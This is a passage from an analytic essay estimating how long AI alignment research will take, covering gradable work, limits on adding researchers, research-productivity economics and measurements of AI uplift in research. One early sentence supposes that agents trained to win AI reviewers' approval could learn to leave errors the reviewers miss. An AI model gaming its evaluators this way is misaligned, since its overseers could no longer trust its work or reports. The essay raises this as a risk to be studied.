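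A more ambitious reply is that gradable and empirical work can make the remaining work easier to judge. Carlsmith imagines large numbers of automated researchers running experiments on how to supervise AI, how training in one area affects behaviour in another, and how to interpret what happens inside a model. Better tools from these experiments would help people decide when to trust an agent's conceptual work. Wen and colleagues chose their problem for a similar reason. If agents found a general method for weak supervisors to train strong models, people could use it to train agents for research that can't be scored.

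This is plausible but so far only a plan. Moving from gradable to ungradable work depends on methods that transfer, and in the April study one method made coding results worse and another produced no measurable gain in production. Bowkis and colleagues add that training an agent on easy-to-check tasks helps only if good performance carries over to hard-to-check ones, which is difficult to confirm when nobody can reliably judge those.

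AI reviewers might provide the missing score. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the AI reviews seemed better than the agents' research, which suggests that developers could use the reviewers to train better AI researchers. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good. Training agents to win the reviewers' approval could also leave the errors that the reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues fear will happen with human reviewers.

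Until someone finds a way for agents to do alignment work that can't be graded, the gradable share of the work matters more than the exchange rate between agent-hours and human hours. By Dearnaley's rough figures, about 90,000 person-years of work remain. If four fifths of that were gradable and agents did all of it without using any researcher time, people would still have to supply 18,000 researcher-years, which would take a field of 1,100 people about 16 years. If only half were gradable, the rest would take them about 41 years. These figures are the same whether an agent-hour is worth a full human hour or a quarter of one, but they depend on the gradable share, which nobody seems to have estimated.

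## Whether researcher-years add up as the field grows

The estimates of 16 and 41 years assume that a field twice as large would finish in half the time. If that were true, a hundred people working for one year would achieve as much as one person working for a hundred years. Critics have long doubted this for large projects, and some alignment researchers think it is especially wrong for alignment.

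Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, criticized the man-month as a unit of effort in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to communicate. This is true of reaping wheat but not of bearing a child, which takes nine months however many women are assigned. Software lies in between, and coordinating it gets harder as the team grows. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of a hundred has 4,950.

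New recruits also take up experienced staff's time. In one of Brooks's examples, a team of three is behind schedule and adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, the project loses three man-months to unplanned work. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

His argument applies better to a team than to a whole field. Most alignment groups don't need to coordinate closely with each other, and a field that recruits over several years has time to train people.

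### Stacking and serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on alignment theory, says that alignment researchers don't "stack". Stacking would mean getting several people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, so that the work takes much less calendar time. Soares tried a few ways of doing this, and none worked. In his toy model, every research vision takes 30 years to carry out, however many people have one.

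More people still help in this model, because they make it more likely that somebody has a vision that works. If each vision has an independent 5% chance of working, ten people with different visions have a 40% chance that at least one will work, and fifty people have a 92% chance. But even a thousand people would have to wait 30 years for the result. Extra researchers raise the chance of success without bringing the date forward, and the formula for converting researcher-years into a date can't represent that.

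One reader replied that nobody should have expected researchers' work to add up perfectly. Nobody thinks a million people could build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people could. The reader also thought Soares's failures were weak evidence, because coordinating people is a different skill from research, and even very successful managers fail many times. A few failed attempts can't show whether the difficulty lay in alignment or in the management.

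Soares's claim is also about people capable of leading research. Someone leading a project may finish sooner if she has engineers to run her experiments. A headcount doesn't distinguish between adding engineers, which could speed up each line of research, and adding leaders, which would let the field pursue more lines at once.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares distinguishes work that many people can do at once from work that needs serial time, where each step depends on the one before and adding people doesn't reduce the calendar time. He imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years, of which people can do 900 in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can shorten them.

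Forty people could finish all of this in 25 years, with four on the slow pieces and 36 on the rest. Four thousand people would also need 25 years, although 1,000 person-years divided by 4,000 people is three months. The slow pieces are only a tenth of the work, but putting more than four people on them wouldn't finish them sooner.

Soares expects theoretical work to be the slow part. He doubts that anyone could have produced something like Einstein's general relativity, or Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without spending years rebuilding the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until the next generation learns enough to see the problem and is young enough to find a new approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doesn't expect the field to get through them in five years, whatever its size.

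Some people expect plenty of researcher-years later, because they think many of the best researchers will switch to alignment once dangerous AI is close, even if few calendar years are left by then. Soares replies that this helps only if little of the remaining work is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. If he is right, a thousand researcher-years supplied in a rush at the end are worth much less than a thousand spread over decades.

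The toy model shows how a researcher-year total can mislead, but it isn't evidence that alignment has a 25-year step. Soares made up the numbers and says his real view is more complex. His historical examples are also famous breakthroughs in mathematics and physics, where one would expect the longest chains of dependent ideas.

### Alignment work that divides well

A reader of the post raised this last point and added that engineering is usually much easier to divide, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that an enormous number of engineers could probably work on it in parallel once researchers have a framework. Both sides agree that engineering is easier to divide than theory, but they disagree about which one alignment mostly needs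 now.

Soares thinks the work of studying existing AI systems' behaviour is easy to divide, since many people can make observations at once. He can imagine most of the person-years going into a huge effort to understand the first artificial mind. A large headcount would then be useful, but if some theoretical step took longer, that step would determine when the work was finished.

Much current alignment work can be divided among researchers. Agents in Anthropic's August 2026 study worked on ten alignment failures separately, without having to fix sycophancy before starting on deception. Dividing a single problem is harder, as it was for the nine agents in the April study when they had no separate starting directions.

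Empirical work can have serial steps too. One reader of Soares's post gave the example of interpretability, where researchers may first have to find a good way to interpret transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. After that, many people can apply the method to different parts of different models.

Another reader found Soares's argument persuasive only if success requires a comprehensive theory of alignment. If less rigorous methods are enough to align AI systems at about human level, people could use those systems to help align the next ones. This idea resembles Carlsmith's hope for automated research and is open to the same doubt about judging conceptual work.

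Another objection was that people can favour serial work only if they know which work is serial, and they may learn that from the results of parallel work. Someone who starts a 25-year theoretical project today might discover after ten years that a small experiment would have shown it was unnecessary.

### The parallelization penalty

Economists who study growth have a formula for the loss that occurs when many people work at once. It is the one Whitfill and Wu used, with the number of researchers, L, in place of effective effort:

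rate of progress = θ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the existing stock of knowledge, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress per year. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress per year by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

The table shows how much progress 100 researcher-years produce when different numbers of people supply them. It sets φ to zero, so past results make further progress neither easier nor harder, and measures progress in years of one person's work.

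| How people supply 100 researcher-years | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person for 100 years | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 people for 10 years | 100 | 56 | 32 |
| 100 people for 1 year | 100 | 32 | 10 |

Part of the penalty comes from duplication. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory owner who doubles every input can always double output by making the same things twice. But two research teams that write the same paper have achieved little more than one. In alignment, the second paper may be more useful than this suggests, because mistakes could be very harmful and an independent check makes them less likely, though a check is still different from a new result.

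Nobody seems to have estimated λ for alignment, and economists don't agree on it for research in general. When researchers pooled the available estimates in 2020, they found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses a λ of 1 in its main calculations and 0.75 as a check. It says λ could be above 1 because researchers benefit from one another's presence, and suggests that the penalty for adding researchers is larger when a field tries to double within a year than when it grows gradually. If so, λ is lower for a sudden rush into alignment than for growth of 20–30% a year.

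Measuring λ in alignment would also require separating its effect from that of a shortage of computing power. With equal weights on people and compute, an elasticity of 1 and no extra chips, ten times the researchers supply 3.2 times the effort. A λ of 0.5 gives the same 3.2 even if chips are plentiful. Someone who saw a team grow tenfold and make about three times the progress couldn't tell whether its members lacked chips or kept repeating each other's work. If both problems applied in full, the team would make only 1.8 times the progress.

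Trammell's main complaint is that the formula has no ceiling. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would always make a thousand times the progress. He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Better simulators might let them test more ideas at once, and he calls such tools "parallelization technology".

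He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a shortage of such tools, so a human field of one or two thousand people may be far from any ceiling, though a company running millions of agents could reach one.

Trammell says the question has barely been studied and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. The weak-to-strong task from Anthropic's April study would suit this. Researchers could run one, three, nine and 27 agents for five days and compare their scores. Because the score can't go much above 0.97, they would need to measure how quickly each group improved.

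### Fishing out

The exponent φ describes how past results affect future ones. According to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024), a positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier (standing on shoulders), and a negative φ means that they make new ones harder (fishing out).

Bloom and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that research gets harder. They measure effort by dividing research spending by the pay of a skilled worker, which gives the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate. If an industry spent $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earned $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earned $80,000, it had 1,000 effective researchers in both years. It may have employed only 500 scientists and spent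 the rest of the money on equipment.

This method counts equipment as well as people, and a lower-paid recruit adds less to the count. An AI company that spent two thirds of its research budget on compute would have about three effective researchers for each person on its research staff, if those staff earned the wage used in the calculation. The count would also rise if the company bought more chips without hiring anyone.

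Bloom and colleagues then divide the yearly percentage improvement in a technology by the number of effective researchers. This measure of research productivity fell in nearly every case they examined. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many effective researchers by the end as at the start. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

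The size of the decline depends on which researchers one counts. Different ways of adding up the chip industry's research give factors between 8 and 26. Counting only Intel gives 347, mainly because Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and then grew enormously. Comparing progress in alignment with the staff of one fast-growing company could overstate a decline in the same way.

### Percentage improvements and fixed totals

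Clancy thinks the main dispute is about whether percentage improvement is the right measure. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. This was 1.5% of the yield in 1980 but about 1% by 2008. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas had become harder to find, while others would disagree because the same effort still added the same number of bushels.

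The difference is even larger for chips. A doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971, so each effective researcher added more than 100,000 times as many. With λ at 1, these figures imply a φ of about 0.8, which means that past results helped a great deal, though not enough for a constant number of researchers to sustain the doublings. Research productivity fell at a similar rate for corn, about 5% a year, but yields grew by only 1–1.5% a year. This implies a φ well below zero, which means that past results made further gains harder.

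Stating alignment's difficulty as a fixed number of researcher-years assumes a fixed amount of work. On that assumption, falling percentage improvements needn't matter, as long as each researcher-year completes as much of the work as the last. If alignment methods instead have to keep up with models whose abilities grow exponentially, percentage improvement is the better measure, and the evidence from chips suggests that a constant number of alignment researchers would fall behind.

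### Criticism of the evidence

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from economic growth. They found that patents per research dollar rose across all American firms between 1977 and 2017. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker didn't weaken, but other causes of growth weakened. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly attributes slower growth to markets that have become worse at turning inventions into productivity.

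The patent data still show diminishing returns to doing more research at once. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% in the earliest years and 0.48% in the latest. At those rates, doubling the spending would bring 20–39% more patents. Fort and colleagues don't claim that the spending caused the increase, and patents cover only some ideas.

Alignment has a similar gap between ideas and results. Researchers might keep finding good methods at the same rate while AI companies become slower to use them. Deployed models would then improve less per researcher-year, even though the research had not become harder.

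Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. Because productivity growth stagnated anyway, they conclude that research results must be becoming obsolete faster. This could be a serious problem for anyone adding up past alignment work. If methods developed for the models of 2022 don't work on those of 2026, the total still includes the researcher-years spent on those methods, even though that work adds little to what is useful now.

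Ekerdt and Wu accept that measured productivity has fallen, but think much of the fall comes from recruiting less able people. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and they estimate that the average researcher's ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. Weighting by pay doesn't fully correct for this, because they attribute most of the decline in ability to the expansion of college education, which also lowers the average graduate wage that Bloom and colleagues divide by. Economy-wide research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, so a halving of average ability would still leave a fourfold fall to explain.

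Despite these disputes, Clancy finds considerable agreement that, across many measures, keeping up a constant percentage rate of progress has taken more and more research effort. People disagree about whether that means ideas are harder to find.

### Whether a young field runs out of ideas

The chip and crop industries were already mature when these records began. A field that has done about 60% of its work in the last five years may still have plenty of easy ideas left, and may also be getting better at finding them. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that, over the long run of history, people's ability to find ideas has generally grown faster than ideas have become harder to find.

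Better models are one reason to expect alignment research to get easier. A reader of Soares's post noted that small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits have internal features that people can't interpret, while the features of larger networks trained on photographs mostly make sense. Researchers who had only the small networks could have worked for years without finding the interpretable features. Alignment researchers also share more tools and results than they used to. Public benchmarks for deception and sycophancy let a new group start testing methods without first inventing a way to measure the problem.

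Researchers in young fields also have less to learn before starting. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors are getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, probably because they need to master more existing knowledge. Large fields may also become slower to accept new ideas. Clancy cites a study which found that the most-cited papers are replaced more slowly as a field grows. Neither problem should be severe in a field of one or two thousand people, though many alignment researchers first have to learn machine learning, which is a much larger field.

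But better tools may help with only some of the work. If alignment is missing a new basic concept, as Soares thinks, more benchmarks won't necessarily help researchers find it. The field could then become more productive at empirical research every year while making no progress on the part that determines when alignment is solved.

Output per alignment researcher would be useful evidence, but nobody seems to have measured it well. The number of safety papers at the big conferences has grown much faster than McAleese's headcount, but people who aren't on his list probably wrote most of them, so we can learn almost nothing about productivity by comparing the two. Nobody seems to have measured how often human alignment researchers duplicate each other's work, either.

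### Newcomers and the people who train them

A fast-growing field also has many beginners. The student's career calculator weights a person's first two years at 0.30, the next two at 0.70 and later years at 0.80, which gives a rough idea of the effect. If nobody leaves, the field's growth rate determines the share of people at each stage.

| Yearly growth | Under 2 years' experience | 2–4 years | Over 4 years | Average weight |
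|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 21% | 32% | 22% | 47% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 41% | 24% | 35% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 56% | 25% | 20% | 0.50 |

When the field grows 50% a year, more than half of its researchers have under two years' experience, and the average researcher-year is worth about a fifth less than at 21% growth. In Dearnaley's scenario of five years at 50% growth, the headcount grows 7.6-fold, but the experience-weighted workforce only about sixfold.

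A field that keeps growing at 50% a year keeps an average weight of 0.50, so newcomers cause the unit to drift only when the growth rate changes. If growth stopped, the average would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 within four years with no new hires. A forecast made during a hiring boom could therefore underestimate what the same people will achieve later.

The weights leave out the time that experienced researchers spend on training, which Brooks thought very important. MATS found a shortage of senior supervisors, which suggests that this time is scarce in alignment. If the field has grown 21–30% a year, about 210–280 of the 604 technical researchers on McAleese's revised list would have more than four years' experience. Fellows may supply 500–600 researcher-years in 2026, which means about 500–600 fellows at any one time, or roughly two or three for each experienced researcher.

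If each fellow needed three hours of supervision a week, the experienced researchers would spend about five to nine hours a week supervising. This probably overstates the burden, because some supervisors work at universities or companies outside the list, and some fellows study governance. But the estimate leaves out everyone the organizations hire directly, who also need training.

Departures would make the newcomer effect worse. If many fellows leave after a few months, the field trains them but loses the years when they would have been more productive. Recruits from elsewhere in AI would reduce the effect, since someone who has trained large models for ten years may need only a few months to become useful.

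As the field grows, new recruits could be more or less able than earlier ones. Ekerdt and Wu found that people who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were less able than average. Alignment may differ, because its early members joined a small and obscure field largely out of concern about AI. As the field becomes better paid and better known, it may attract more able people. A larger field may also include more varied approaches. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

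## How much more a researcher gets done with AI assistance

By the student's weights, an experienced researcher gets two to three times as much done in a year as a beginner. AI tools could raise everyone's output by a similar factor at once. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance increases what a person gets done in a given time. If uplift rose from 1 to 2 across the field, the worth of a researcher-year, q, would double. Anyone who already counts agents' work as separate researcher-years has to exclude it from uplift to avoid counting it twice.

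Published estimates of the multiplier range from a little under 1 to 12. Better models explain part of the spread, but much of it comes from differences in what people measured and whom they asked.

### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-known controlled evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

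That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
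| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Saving 18% of the time on a task is an uplift of about 1.2. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the measurements alone don't establish that AI helped. METR thinks AI probably did help, and by more than the trial measured, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI tended to be missing from the trial.

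By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part in METR's trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, and a trial that leaves out such tasks will miss the largest gains.

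Some developers were also less likely to finish the remaining tasks if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. Others worked on something unrelated while their agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR thinks the missing people and tasks are a minority, which limits the error, but it calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

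METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

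This result measures the uplift of one model over another, not how much faster either group was than people working alone. It is also a small, preliminary result on a task scored by time. But if the same thing happened across a whole field, changing the model would nearly double the value of a researcher-year without changing the headcount.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Trials are slow and expensive, so most uplift figures come from surveys. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including researchers, software engineers, academics and PhD students, how AI had changed their work. METR separated gains in speed from gains in value. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in an hour instead of a week, but if she wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI, her project has gained very little.

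The median answer was that AI made people three times as fast. The same people also answered three different questions about how much AI multiplied the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2.

One of METR's value questions is close to a conversion into researcher-years. It asked respondents how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to this question than to the one about how many months the same work would have taken them alone, because several copies would get in each other's way. The answers weren't clearly higher, which may mean respondents weren't working them out very carefully.

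There are other reasons to think the answers are too high. The median respondent retrospectively claimed an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among different people. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to fill in a long survey about AI.

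METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for their optimism, or overcorrected. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

### Why faster tasks make projects only somewhat faster

Even an accurate figure for tasks overstates the uplift on a project if AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes

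1 / (p/s + 1 − p)

times faster. If half the work becomes ten times faster, that half shrinks to 5% of the original time and the other half still takes 50%, so the project is 1.8 times faster. If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, the project is 5.3 times faster. Making the affected work instantaneous would raise these figures only to 2 and 10.

This assumes that a researcher keeps doing the same things in the same proportions. She could instead take advantage of cheap code by running more experiments and spending less time thinking about which ones to run. METR (2026) models this with the same kind of production function that economists use for people and compute, except that the two inputs are a researcher's coding and everything else she does. If she divides her time as well as possible, her output rises by a factor of

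[p·s^(σ−1) + 1 − p]^(1/(σ−1)),

where p is the share of her time that went on coding before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest. At σ = 1 the formula becomes s^p. The table gives the result when coding becomes ten times faster.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
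| 90% | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

METR doesn't know which elasticity is right for AI research, so it tries a range of values. An estimate that alignment needs 100,000 researcher-years seems to fit the first column best, at least if the problem requires certain pieces of each kind of work.

The assumption matters even more when AI does part of the research at almost no cost. Tadepalli derives a ceiling on output in this case, which depends on the share of tasks only people can do. With his elasticity of 0.61, automating half of all research tasks could multiply output by at most almost 6, and automating 90% could multiply it by at most about 370. With an elasticity of zero, the ceilings are again 2 and 10.

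Even when time savings on tasks are measured accurately, the gain in output can be much smaller. METR (2026) worked through an example in which people completed the tasks they brought to Claude five times faster. Those tasks had a weight of only 0.11 in all work, so with an elasticity of 1 the gain in output was 0.11 × ln 5, which METR gives as around 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because people tend to bring Claude the versions of a task where it helps most, and their other work of the same general type may speed up much less.

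### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Several AI companies now publish figures on their own researchers. Anthropic reports the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. This share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

The share of work Claude does can be converted into a rough estimate of uplift. If that 26% used to take 26% of people's time, and supervising Claude takes no time, they can now do about 1.35 times as much. Supervision does take time, which lowers the estimate, but Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, which raises it.

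METR tried to measure the effect of AI assistance on Anthropic's progress by examining internal data and interviewing employees for 11 weeks, and published the results on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 in the technical report for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models.

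METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the total speedup is a factor of 1.9, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.7. These central figures are consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding of no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

Others read the evidence differently. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher,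 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

This is hard for outsiders to settle. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

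Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express describes this as double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's.

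The polls and the index may conflict less than they seem. If compute has a two-thirds share in a company's research and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 1, making every researcher 12 times as productive raises total effort only about 2.3-fold. There are also good reasons to doubt the 12-fold figure. A person who keeps doing the same mix of tasks can be 12 times as productive overall only if at least 92% of her work has become much faster, and METR's interviews suggested that people still mostly used AI as an assistant.

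OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. More than half of the shorter tasks and nearly two thirds of the longer ones therefore still needed a person in October. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

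OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone who would give up 40% of the team thinks the remaining 60% with agents would do at least as much as the whole team without them. That implies an uplift of at least about 1.7 if output is proportional to team size. The question is hypothetical, but people may find it easier to imagine losing colleagues than to guess a multiplier.

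The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at OpenAI's list prices. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, an eight-hour day costs $1,200. Converting the agents' work by cost would therefore count one OpenAI researcher as three people, well above the 1.7 implied by the headcount question.

### Nine percent for each point

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already speeds up AI research enough to cause self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

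They derive their threshold by tracing a 1% increase in research effort through a feedback loop. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort goes with 1% more efficiency. From the relation between index scores and training compute, they estimate that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least another 1%, so each full point has to raise it by about 15%.

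They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. They cite METR's first trial as evidence that studies hadn't conclusively shown any uplift on engineering work when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Staff surveyed for the technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, said it made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%, because 1.09^16 ≈ 4.

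The 9% therefore depends almost entirely on one self-report, which Cunningham and colleagues call very likely an overestimate. The report was about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8, a different model. If the true uplift was 2-fold, the highest of METR's survey medians for value, each point was worth about 4%. The 12-fold gain from the Slack polls would give 17% per point, which is above the threshold, but that gain came from a more advanced model than Opus 4.8 and should probably be spread over more than 16 points. Labour is also only part of research effort, so total effort rises by less than the uplift for researchers.

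The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold. Replacing the threefold figure with tenfold alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below 9%. They also think the value of a point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the latest models add. Their conclusion that AI research isn't yet accelerating by itself is reasonable on their central figures, but modest changes to the inputs can reverse it.

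How quickly the value of a researcher-year changes matters more for counting researcher-years than whether the loop explodes. That value would double after eight more points at 9% a point, or after almost 18 at 4%.

### Uplift in alignment research

None of these figures describes alignment research specifically. METR's trials measured software development, its pilot measured the speed of a script, and its assessment of Anthropic concerned model capabilities. OpenAI does report how much labour goes into its safety work. The workweeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as the company hired people and moved others from different projects. That growth doesn't show whether researchers got more done each week.

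Some of the coding evidence should apply to alignment research. An alignment researcher who mainly fine-tunes models and runs benchmarks does much the same engineering as a capabilities researcher, and the participants in METR's pilot were working on scripts for this kind of work. Agents' results on scored alignment problems also suggest that AI can help a good deal with it.

METR's staff are perhaps the closest thing to a safety group in its survey, since McAleese includes the organization in his count of the field. Their low answers may mean AI helps less with this kind of work, and METR lists the possibility that its staff do different tasks from other respondents. But their knowledge of the earlier trial could explain the low answers just as well, so the answers are weak evidence about alignment.

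Alignment researchers vary a lot in how they divide their time. Suppose AI makes coding and running experiments ten times faster and does nothing for the rest of the work. An interpretability researcher who spends 70% of her time on coding and experiments would get 2.7 times as much done, and a theorist who spends 10% of her time on them would get 1.1 times as much done. A year of work from each might have been worth about the same before AI, and each would still count as one researcher-year. Someone who thinks alignment mostly needs more experiments should therefore expect AI to shorten the work far more than someone who thinks it needs a new theory.

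AI may help with the theory too. Suppose half the time on a project goes to turning a vague worry into a precise question, and the other half to well-specified work. Africa guessed that AI could double productivity on the first half. If AI also makes the second half ten times faster, the whole project becomes 3.3 times faster. Speeding up the well-specified work another tenfold would raise this only to 3.9. If that work stayed ten times faster but AI made people four times as productive at finding the question, the project would be 5.7 times faster.

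## What a drifting unit does to difficulty estimates, and the proposed repairs

Published uplift figures range from a little under 1 to 12, and any of them would change how soon a field completes a stated number of researcher-years. The size of the change depends on how fast the field is growing and on whether the uplift happens once or keeps increasing.

### One difficulty estimate, five dates

The following case is purely illustrative. Suppose alignment needs another 10,000 researcher-years, measured in today's researcher-years, and 620 people are working on it, which was McAleese's original count of technical researchers. If the field grows smoothly, the time it needs is

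T = ln(1 + g·N/W) / g.

N is the remaining difficulty, W is the work the field does per year at the start, and g is the continuous rate at which that yearly amount grows. For growth of 21% a year, g is ln 1.21, or about 0.191. Without growth, the remaining work takes N/W, or 16.1 years. With growth, it takes ln(1 + gN/W)/g, which is ln(1 + 3.07)/0.191, or 7.4 years.

The other assumptions change only W or g. A parallelization penalty that raises effort to the power 0.5 halves g. If every researcher-year is worth double from the start, W becomes 1,240. If productivity doubles every year, g rises by ln 2 to about 0.884.

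| Assumption | Years needed | Researcher-years people actually work |
|---|---|---|
| Constant field | 16.1 | 10,000 |
| 21% growth a year | 7.4 | 10,000 |
| 21% growth, effort raised to the power 0.5 | 9.8 | 17,700 |
| 21% growth, every year worth double | 4.9 | 5,000 |
| 21% growth, productivity doubling annually | 3.1 | 2,600 |

The problem is equally hard in every row, but the labour people put into it varies almost sevenfold. Someone counting researcher-years afterwards would conclude that the estimate of 10,000 was far too high in the last row and too low in the third.

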